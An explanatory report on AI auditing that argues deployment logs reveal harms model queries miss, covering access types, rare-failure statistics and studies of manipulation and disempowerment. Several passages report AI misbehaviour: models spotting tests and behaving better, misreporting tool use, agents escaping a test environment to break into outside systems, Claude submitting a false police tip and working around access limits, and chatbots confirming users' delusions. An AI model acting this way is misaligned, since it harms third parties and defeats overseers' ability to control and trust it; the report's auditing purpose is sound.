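# Harms from AI that show up in deployment logs but not in tests of the model

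## What deployment logs contain and what model access shows

An AI audit is an outside check on what an AI system does and whether its provider's claims about it are true. Auditors include specialist evaluators, academics and regulators. Most of them study the model itself, either by sending it questions and grading the answers or by inspecting its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to an input. Deployment logs, by contrast, are the provider's records of real use: conversations, the actions of AI agents, times, accounts, model versions and decisions to block or ban.

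An auditor with a full copy of a chatbot's weights can put a thousand test questions to the model and count the false answers. The auditor still can't tell how many people the chatbot misled last week, because the deployment logs, not the weights, record who asked what and how often. Some harms show up only in the logs because they build up over weeks of use or across thousands of accounts, while each reply looks harmless on its own.

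### What auditors mean by access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies three terms from software testing to AI and adds a fourth. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs. White-box access gives full access to the system, including the weights, the activations (the signals inside the network as it works on an input), the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output) and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two and may include some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. The fourth term, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as methods, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results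 of internal tests.

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of the leading commercial models had been mainly black-box, as far as the public knew, and they thought this was not enough. A single query can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but without further assumptions, no finite set of queries can prove that none exists. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor who wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently could sample its replies, but might miss the cases where it does. Showing that the model's internal activity does not differ at all between the two kinds of user would be much stronger evidence that it does not pander in this way.

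Even a result that strong is about what the model would do. If an auditor found, for example, that the model changes its answers to suit a user's politics, the auditor would still not know how many users had told the model their politics. Outside-the-box access comes closer to providing that kind of information, and Casper and colleagues observe that evaluators who do not know how a company deploys its system cannot make a practical assessment of its wider effects on society. But their list treats "deployment details" as facts about the product, like code and documentation, and does not name records of what users did with it.

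### The use case information gap

Two months later, in August 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation in Washington, published a report on those records, *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024). AI companies let researchers probe their products for possible harmful uses, but told them almost nothing about how people used the products. *Grounding AI Policy* called this the "use case information gap". Lawmakers could read long lists of harms that might occur, but could not learn which did occur, how often, or whether there were others that nobody had thought to list.

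In early 2024, testers found that leading chatbots gave wrong information about US elections, including wrong polling places. Shortly afterwards, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions anywhere in the world. That may have protected voters or cut them off from useful information. Nicholas points out that the effect depends on how many people were asking Gemini about elections and what they asked, which outsiders had no data on.

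Much of what people do on social media is public, so researchers and journalists can notice a new harm without the company's help. Nicholas gives the example of TikTok contributing to children eating laundry pods. Outsiders saw it happening and raised the alarm, which allowed local health officials to respond. A chatbot that recommended something equally dangerous would do so in a private conversation. People do discuss their chatbot use on public forums, and OpenAI searched such forums for harmful uses of GPT-2, an early model, before deciding whether to release its weights. It found none, but this is weak evidence because people with something to hide seldom post about it. Nicholas also suspects that forum posts reflect what people hope to do with AI more than what they actually do.

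The debate over auditors' access has since stayed mostly on the older questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into how deeply the evaluator can see into the model, how much the company explains about it, and how many days the evaluation lasts. That division is sensible for testing whether a model could help build a weapon, but usage records have little place in it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much different resources help an auditor. They found that access to the model's hidden layers was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another, while extra data and computing power mattered more for estimating unequal treatment of two groups. "Data" in their experiments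 means the number of queries the auditor may make, and they mention logs only as a resource that later work could add.

Other papers include logs but classify them differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists system logs, monitoring dashboards and user complaints separately from weights and activations among the things a company might open to an auditor. Its glossary, though, counts a sample of internal logs as one form of grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs but not the weights. A company that promises grey-box access could therefore provide either activations or logs without the other. It is clearer to treat deployment logs as a separate kind of access and to use "model access" only for querying or inspecting the model.

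Evaluators can have deep access to models without any access to users' records. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. One of them is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what its staff will see over six weeks on site: a handful of models (at least one of them internal), the models' raw reasoning, safety documents, and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. The list does not include conversations with real users.

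### One log record, field by field

Logs differ from company to company, but some fields are common. The example record below shows them for an imaginary chatbot app that can also send messages on its user's behalf.

| Field | Entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Message text | The user asks whether to skip Sunday lunch with a sister, and adds that the chatbot is easier to talk to. The reply is sympathetic and offers to send an apology. | The content of the exchange |
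| Time | Tuesday 10 November 2026, 01:52 | When the message arrived |
| Session identifier | S-7731, message 94 | Which sitting the message belongs to, and how long the sitting has run |
| Account identifier | U-20418 | Which account wrote it, under a code that need not reveal a name |
| Model version | Build of 3 November | Which model produced the reply |
| System prompt | Version 31: be warm, recall earlier chats | The standing instructions that the app's maker gives the model, usually out of the user's sight |
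| Experiment group | Group B, long memory on | Which variant of the product this user has, where the company is comparing variants |
| Safety-classifier scores | Self-harm 0.04, fraud 0.01 | Ratings from automatic filters that scan each exchange for listed dangers |
| User feedback | Thumbs up | What the user thought of the reply |
| Tool calls | One text message to the sister | What the system did outside the conversation |
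| Enforcement action | None | Whether the company warned, blocked or banned the user |

Nothing in this record would trouble a reviewer, since the filters found no danger, the user was pleased, and people often skip lunch. The record becomes informative when an analyst combines it with others. Putting all the records with the code U-20418 in time order produces a user-level record, which might show a first late-night chat in August and one every night since October. Sorting all the records from one week by topic and type of user gives the usage distribution, which is how often each kind of user, request and situation occurs in real use. Comparing group B with users who lack the long memory might show whether that feature lengthens late-night chats. The fields an auditor needs depend on the harm.

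Much of this does not require reading conversations. Times, session lengths, account links and feature settings, which together make up the telemetry, describe use without its content. Nicholas similarly distinguishes chat logs from their metadata, and also lists error reports, refusals, requests to regenerate a reply, device details and location. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a small working example, a research tool that lets social scientists put a chatbot into an online study. Its database stores each message with its time, the system prompt, codes for the participant, the experiment and the conversation, and the amount of text each participant used.

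Logs don't always show what a user intends. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an unpaid payment. The request could read the same whether the user is running a scam or facing an awkward conversation with an associate who owes money. Logs also reveal little about why a model replied as it did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the model's activations and the full text assembled as its input exist only briefly, and that companies rarely save them. Explaining a bad reply therefore often requires both the log, to establish what happened and which version of the model was running, and access to the model, to test why it happened.

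### Who holds the records

Which fields a developer can hold depends on how people access the model. When people use the developer's own app, the developer can hold every field in the table. Nicholas read the privacy policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Copilot and Grok in 2024 and found that all five monitored use but kept the data for different lengths of time.

Many people instead use a model inside another company's product, such as a bank's assistant or a tutoring site. The product's maker then has the accounts, the system prompt, the tool calls and the conversations. The model's developer receives the requests that the product sends, and usually knows which business sent them but not which person was typing. *EduWild* (2026), a dataset of chatbots that teachers configured for their courses, uses prompts, settings and conversations exported from Playlab, the education platform that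 hosted the chatbots. Of the 1,726 conversations, 900 came from the intended users. The chatbots' creators and other educators produced the rest while trying them out, so counting every conversation would have nearly doubled the apparent use by the intended users.

This split can leave each party with only part of the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a case in which a financial advice firm deploys another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the traces of the assistant's actions, so it can reconstruct how the advice changed, but it cannot look inside the model. The developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who arrives afterwards sees only the harmful outputs unless one of the two companies cooperates. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy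 (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, are more hopeful about regulators. Their survey of auditors lists reviewing documentation or logs among regulators' typical tasks, but they expect outside researchers to work from inputs and outputs alone.

Cloud companies could also hold deployment logs. A business can rent a model that runs on the machines of a host such as Microsoft, and the host could in principle monitor the traffic. Nicholas warns that surveillance by the host raises greater privacy concerns, since many unrelated products run on its machines.

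Some AI use leaves no central record. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Meta's Llama and run it on their own hardware, where the only logs are the ones they choose to keep. Some business customers of the large developers also have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their data, though the customer still may. The Simple Chat guidance recommends that researchers arrange zero retention with the model provider and keep a full database on servers they control.

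Users can sometimes get a copy too. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people may demand the personal data a company holds on them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) relied on this right. Its researchers recruited ChatGPT users through a crowdsourcing site, showed them how to request their conversation histories, and asked them to donate the files. Researchers can get data this way even when the company is reluctant to share it. But the data cover only people who volunteer, and Nicholas cautions that such downloads often contain just what the user provided, without the surrounding context.

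### Four kinds of harm

Four kinds of harm are especially hard to find or measure without such records. Manipulation occurs when a system changes what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement, for instance through flattery, pressure or misleading claims. Dependency is emotional or practical reliance on a system that grows until it damages the person's life. Brundage and colleagues class emotional dependence as one of the "emergent social phenomena", risks that arise between people and AI systems and are neither misuse nor malfunction.

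Aggregate misuse is harm from many uses that each look minor or acceptable alone. One ghostwritten student essay or flattering product review changes little, but a hundred thousand of them can make grades or reviews worthless. In a slow misuse campaign, someone splits a harmful project over many requests, accounts or months so that no single conversation reveals it. An investigator who links the right accounts may be able to find that person, whereas aggregate misuse may come from many strangers with nobody planning it.

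## Why querying a model cannot measure these harms

How much harm an AI system does depends on how people use it as well as on how the model behaves. To estimate the harm, an auditor could list every situation in which someone might use the system and multiply three quantities for each: how often the situation occurs, how likely the model is to respond badly in it, and how much damage a bad response does to people. Adding up the results gives the expected harm:

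H = Σ f(s) × b(s) × c(s)

Here s is a situation, f is how often it occurs, b is the chance that the model behaves badly in it, and c is the consequences if it does. The sum Σ is over all situations. An auditor can estimate b by querying the model, but learns nothing about f or c that way.

Suppose two companies use the same model, one for a companion app and the other for a coding assistant, and each product handles a million conversations a day. When a lonely user asks whether to end a friendship, the model encourages it 2% of the time. This question comes up in one of every 50 conversations on the companion app and one of every 20,000 on the coding assistant, so the app gives 400 bad replies a day and the assistant gives one. If a tenth of the users who get such a reply act on it, 40 friendships end each day because of the app, and one ends every ten days because of the assistant. An auditor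 with unlimited queries to the model could measure the 2% rate exactly and still not know which product does more harm.

### What queries leave out

The frequencies in the formula make up the usage distribution, which changes over time as well as between products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour by ChatGPT in real use. For a typical kind, the rate varied more during the life of a single model than it changed when OpenAI introduced the next one. OpenAI also revised its system prompts during that time, so changes in what people asked may explain only part of the variation. Even so, a rate an auditor measures one month may be out of date the next.

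The product can change the model's behaviour too. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that commercial products surround a model with search tools, stored documents and safety filters, which may be missing when someone tests the model before release. The filters in a developer's own app may also be missing when another company builds on the same model. An auditor who queries the bare model could therefore get even b wrong.

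Queries also leave out a user's history. A test question usually opens a fresh conversation, but a real user may have months of earlier chats that can determine whether a reply does harm. If someone writes at 2 a.m. that the chatbot is easier to talk to than anyone else, a warm reply is harmless on the first night but may contribute to harm after ninety such nights. An auditor could include an invented history with the question, but there are far too many possible histories to test. Even if each user message could be only one of ten kinds, a conversation with 30 of them could follow 10³⁰ different sequences. Hardly any of these ever happen, and an auditor needs user-level records to find out which ones do.

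Detecting a slow misuse campaign depends on finding links between accounts. Thirty curious strangers and one person with thirty accounts may send the model the same thirty questions, and the model may be right to answer every one. Account records contain the evidence that distinguishes the two cases, such as a shared payment card or network address. An auditor who queries the model can test whether it would help with each step of a harmful project, but not whether anyone is carrying one out.

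Finally, most consequences occur outside the chat, so even the logs are of limited help. If an assistant sends a message or makes a payment, the log records the action, and a user who returns the next day may mention what happened. But evidence that someone lost money or stopped seeing friends is more likely to be in a bank statement or a medical file, or not to be recorded anywhere. To estimate c, an auditor usually needs surveys or other outside data as well as the logs.

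With aggregate misuse, the three quantities are not independent, because the damage from each fake product review depends on how many others there are. Knowing b does not help much either, because models ordinarily write cheerful reviews. An auditor who found that the model writes one every time it is asked would still not know whether there was a problem.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Some failures show up in a single conversation, but so rarely that an auditor needs many trials to catch one. A failure that occurs in one of every 6,000 conversations would happen more than 1,600 times a day on a service with ten million daily conversations. A rate of one in 6,000 is within the range that researchers have measured for severe distortions of users' judgement.

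If each trial has an independent chance p of failing, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 6,000, a test of 1,000 trials will miss the failure about 85% of the time. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 6,000, an auditor needs enough trials without a failure that a run that clean would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were 1 in 6,000. Solving (1 − 1/6,000)ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 18,000 trials. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives the same estimate by dividing three by the rate.

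Estimating the failure rate takes far more trials than setting an upper bound on it. The number of failures in a sample typically varies by about its square root, so estimating the rate to within 10%, with 95% confidence, requires about (1.96 ÷ 0.1)², or 384, failures. At one failure per 6,000 conversations, that takes about 2.3 million conversations. Estimating the rate only to within a factor of two takes roughly eight failures, or 48,000 conversations.

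A person, or more likely another model, also has to grade all these trials. A grader that wrongly flags one clean conversation in 1,000 will raise about six false alarms for every real failure. The problem is just as bad when an auditor searches logs.

An auditor with enough money can run 2.3 million automated queries, but the calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is harder to achieve. If a failure appears only after the hundredth message of a conversation, a million one-message tests will all miss it. The auditor would then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330,000, when the rate in real use could be much higher.

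Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work, in separate sessions, and judge whether each came from a test or an ordinary user. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. In its private reasoning, the model discussed how people were overseeing it in 62% of cases in tests for scheming and 76% in tests for cheating, compared with 0.12% in real use. If a model behaves better when a query looks like a test, more queries of the same kind will make the estimate of harm more precise, but it will still be too low.

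### Substitutes for real use

No amount of querying a model is enough to measure harm. The companion app and the coding assistant run on the same model, so the model's answers to queries cannot explain the 400-fold difference in bad replies between them.

The claim is too strong when applied to finding harm, because a single query can establish that the model will encourage a user's delusion. If an auditor could show that the model never does so, it would no longer matter how often users bring delusions to it. Casper and colleagues pointed out that queries alone cannot prove this, but a very low failure rate in difficult cases is still reassuring. An auditor might also get the frequencies from a source other than the provider, or simulate the missing users.

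In a test with simulated users, one language model plays a person with a given history and temperament and talks to the model under test, perhaps for hundreds of messages. The auditor can run thousands of these conversations at once, including ones that would be unethical to try on real people, such as encouraging a delusion for weeks. These tests are a good way to find out whether a model's behaviour gets worse as a conversation goes on. But the estimated harm depends on how many of the simulated users the auditor makes lonely, how they react to flattery and when they log off, and the obvious way to check those choices is to compare them with logs.

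Simulated users can also make plain mistakes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read transcripts from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a language model plays a customer and an AI agent handles the request. They found errors by the simulated customers. Mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered one measure of the agents' reliability by nearly 50%.

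Simulations are more convincing when they can draw on records. Williams and colleagues tested coding agents using a language model to make up the responses of outside software. At first, a judge comparing a simulated run with the real one mistook the simulation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past responses and read-only versions of network services.

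Another approach is to extrapolate from a small sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query in a sample would lead the model to give a particular harmful response. Most of the probabilities were tiny, but the largest grew in a regular way as the number of queries increased. By extending this trend, the researchers could predict the highest probability in samples up to a thousand times larger. This saves an auditor a great deal of testing. But the trend carries over to real use only if the small sample resembles what real users ask, which the auditor can't confirm without evidence of their queries.

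Tests built from real traffic meet this condition most directly. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. The researchers used these counts as forecasts and compared them with the rates in real use after the newer model's release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

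The forecasts correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, counting only kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that earlier models had handled badly, were right in 7 of 13. The forecasts were worse at estimating the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

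The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. They estimate that if the set-up had matched exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

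OpenAI needed its logs to build these tests and to check the forecasts afterwards. The method covers only part of the problem. The researchers removed account identifiers, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from following one user over time or linking accounts. They left out business customers, traffic from outside developers and users who do not let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. They graded one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but all of the graders checked for things that, unlike dependency, can appear in a single reply.

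Even a sample of a million conversations will probably miss very rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the totals. To do that, an auditor has to know how common risky conversations are, which again depends on how people use the model.

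OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get real conversations, because they are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for agreeing to have their chats published. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

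That is better than nothing, but WildChat is itself a set of old deployment logs, and the researchers could work out its error only by comparing it with OpenAI's private records. The companies with better data have published little on some of the areas where that data would matter most. Strauss and colleagues searched generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and found that only 4% of those from five leading companies dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. The figure was 6% for six leading universities, which mostly lack such data.

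### What model access finds that logs do not

Logs have the opposite weakness because they cover only what has already happened. A model may be able to help design a weapon that no user has yet asked about. An auditor can discover this by asking the model, or by training it further to bring the ability out. Logs from a chatbot are also a poor guide to what the same model will do when its developer first lets it spend money or run code. Williams and colleagues say that conventional stress tests remain crucial for rare, severe failures.

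Logs may also fail to reveal a model's hidden objective, which is a goal it pursues without disclosing. The model's conversations may look normal until it has an opportunity to act on that goal. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which several teams tried to discover such an objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not.

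Their own experiments compared the value of three resources: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries) and computing power. For each combination, they trained a small network, called a probe, to carry out the audit, and measured how well it did. They used the probe's size as the measure of computing power. In two of the three tasks, the score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

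| Audit task | Models audited | What mattered most | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and computing power | More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. |
| Catch a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access | With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the score stayed at 0.50. The raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layers about 0.11 more. |
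| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer | The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less. |

An auditor with access to a model's hidden layers can sometimes make do with fewer transcripts. In the lie-detection task, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without one. With both 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer, the score rose to 0.98. But access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that an auditor will catch its lies in a new setting. Even with full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data.

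None of this required the researchers to know how people use a model, because they chose the inputs themselves. This matters most for the task on unequal treatment, where the gap between two groups is an average over the people in them. Goyal and colleagues drew those people from an artificial population, but someone auditing a real loan-screening system would need to know who applies.

Extending these experiments to deployment logs, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, would be difficult because scoring the probe requires knowing the right answer for every audit. For harm in real use, a researcher would have to get that answer from a provider or invent a population of users.

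Investigators who can see what a model did may also need access to the model. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun the episode to see how often it would happen again.

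### Failures that surfaced in the records afterwards

People discover some failures only by reading what a model did. In an exercise at Anthropic on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects tips about killings in Philadelphia. Claude filled in the site's form as someone who might have information about a case, and submitted it.

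The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). US authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a review of such cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described most of this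 behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents* that Anthropic found these cases in a review that began in July and has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents.

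A test that scored Claude only on completing its tasks could have counted the false tip as a success. Kirgis and colleagues warn that pass-or-fail scores hide this kind of conduct. Their examples include agents that charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. People discovered this by reading the transcripts.

Even with the records, a developer may not find a failure quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude broke into real outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, staff noticed that the search had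 missed a batch. That batch contained the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 100,000 would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of them. To find failures this rare, an auditor needs to search the whole collection, or at least know which part to search.

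These were records of Anthropic's own tests and internal use, not of customers' conversations. OpenAI has tried a related approach on real chats from users whose settings allow it, using models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. A user's annoyance can therefore help identify harms, but not those the user enjoys, such as flattery.

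Even a complete search of Anthropic's transcripts could not have shown what happened to the Philadelphia tip. The police had to check the website's own records. They found the tip there, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

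## Manipulation and distorted judgement in conversations

When a chatbot distorts someone's judgement, the conversation is often the only record, and the person may have enjoyed it. This makes the harm harder to detect than the false tip, which the Philadelphia police could find on their own website.

Suppose a user describes her partner's behaviour and asks a chatbot whether he is lying to her, and it replies that he clearly is. The reply changes little if he is lying and she already knew it, but if he is honest and she was unsure, she may come away with a false belief and end the relationship because of it. The reply could be identical in both cases, so an auditor would need to know what she believed before and after reading it, and what she did next, to tell them apart.

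### Tests with real participants

An experiment can collect some of this information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, so a test that grades only the model's replies cannot measure whether manipulation succeeded. The paper reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

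Participants rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, and rated their opinion again. Afterwards they could act on their opinion, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their pay. For some participants, the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. A comparison group read information cards instead of talking to the model.

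In the policy experiments, these extra instructions raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%. Both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but neither was significantly more persuasive than the other. An auditor who counted manipulative replies would still have rated the version with the extra instructions more than three times as bad. In the investment and health experiments, the instructions made the model more persuasive on some measures. Results also varied by country, with India usually differing from the other two.

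*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a simulation in which a perfectly rational user talks to a chatbot that states only true facts but picks the ones that support what the user already thinks. The user can still become convinced of something false, so fact-checking the replies would not solve the problem.

Experiments like DeepMind's have the advantage of a comparison group. But researchers can't ethically cause real harm, so the supplements and funds were fictitious and the stakes were a few pounds or dollars. The participants weren't discussing their own marriages or illnesses, and researchers need deployment logs to study conversations in which people do.

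### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with the consumer version of Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Anthropic Insights, then called Clio, in which a model reads the conversations and they see only grouped summaries and counts.

The researchers were looking for what they call situational disempowerment, which has three forms. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressuring them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they don't really feel that way. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their position, and if they submitted it, their action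 would not fit their values.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient's treatment and understanding of their own health, where harm depends on how the doctor uses that power.

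Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations where distortion was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each form of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines the paper's definitions with the approximate rates Anthropic published in a summary.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a mild case | Definition of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
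|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude does not correct a mistaken statistic | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

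On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

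In one group of conversation summaries, users repeatedly asked what to text someone they were dating. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", often over more than 50 exchanges. In another group, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and chance events as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

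Claude most often agreed with what the user already suspected, and the user then built on its answer. It seldom made up the false belief itself. In most conversations that could distort beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users also asked for these replies, and Anthropic stresses that they were not being passively manipulated. In DeepMind's experiments, by contrast, the model had a hidden goal. But requested agreement can still bypass the user's judgement. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over many of them.

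Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortions more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in one in 1,200, severe dependency in one in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", in which users defer to Claude as a master or a god, in one in 3,900. Distortion potential and signs that the user had acted on what Claude told them were both generally more common where these factors were stronger. These correlations are useful for deciding which conversations to examine first, but they are weaker evidence about causes because the same model rated everything from the same transcript. A message such as "you know better than me, tell me what to do" could raise the scores for both authority projection and distorted action.

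### Whether distortion is becoming more common

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. Moderate or severe distortion potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

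The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. People were also asking about riskier topics more often, but the rate rose within those topics too. The researchers could not rule out that different people had started leaving feedback, or that users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models might also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, which would make the remaining problems a larger share of the sample.

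One way to separate these explanations is to follow the same people over time. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this with 52 Americans who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. They uploaded their chat histories to a tool that labelled each message and gave the researchers only the labels. The histories covered 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026.

The researchers distinguished between asking an AI for a verdict ("Was my manager unfair?") and asking for help reaching one's own ("What might shape whether it was fair?"). Among subjective personal messages, the odds that a given participant was asking for a verdict or decision rose by about 40% a year. This suggests that individuals are changing how they use AI, so the rise in Anthropic's data may not come entirely from new users.

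However, such requests did not grow significantly as a share of all the participants' messages, and the researchers found no significant overall trend in WildChat. They measured what people asked for, so their results do not show whether the answers distorted anyone's judgement.

### How far to trust the rates

All the rates in *Who's in Charge?* depend on one Claude model's ratings of conversations with Claude. To check the ratings, one person scored 50 conversations for the three forms of distortion and the four amplifying factors (350 ratings). Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement on a subjective question, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe.

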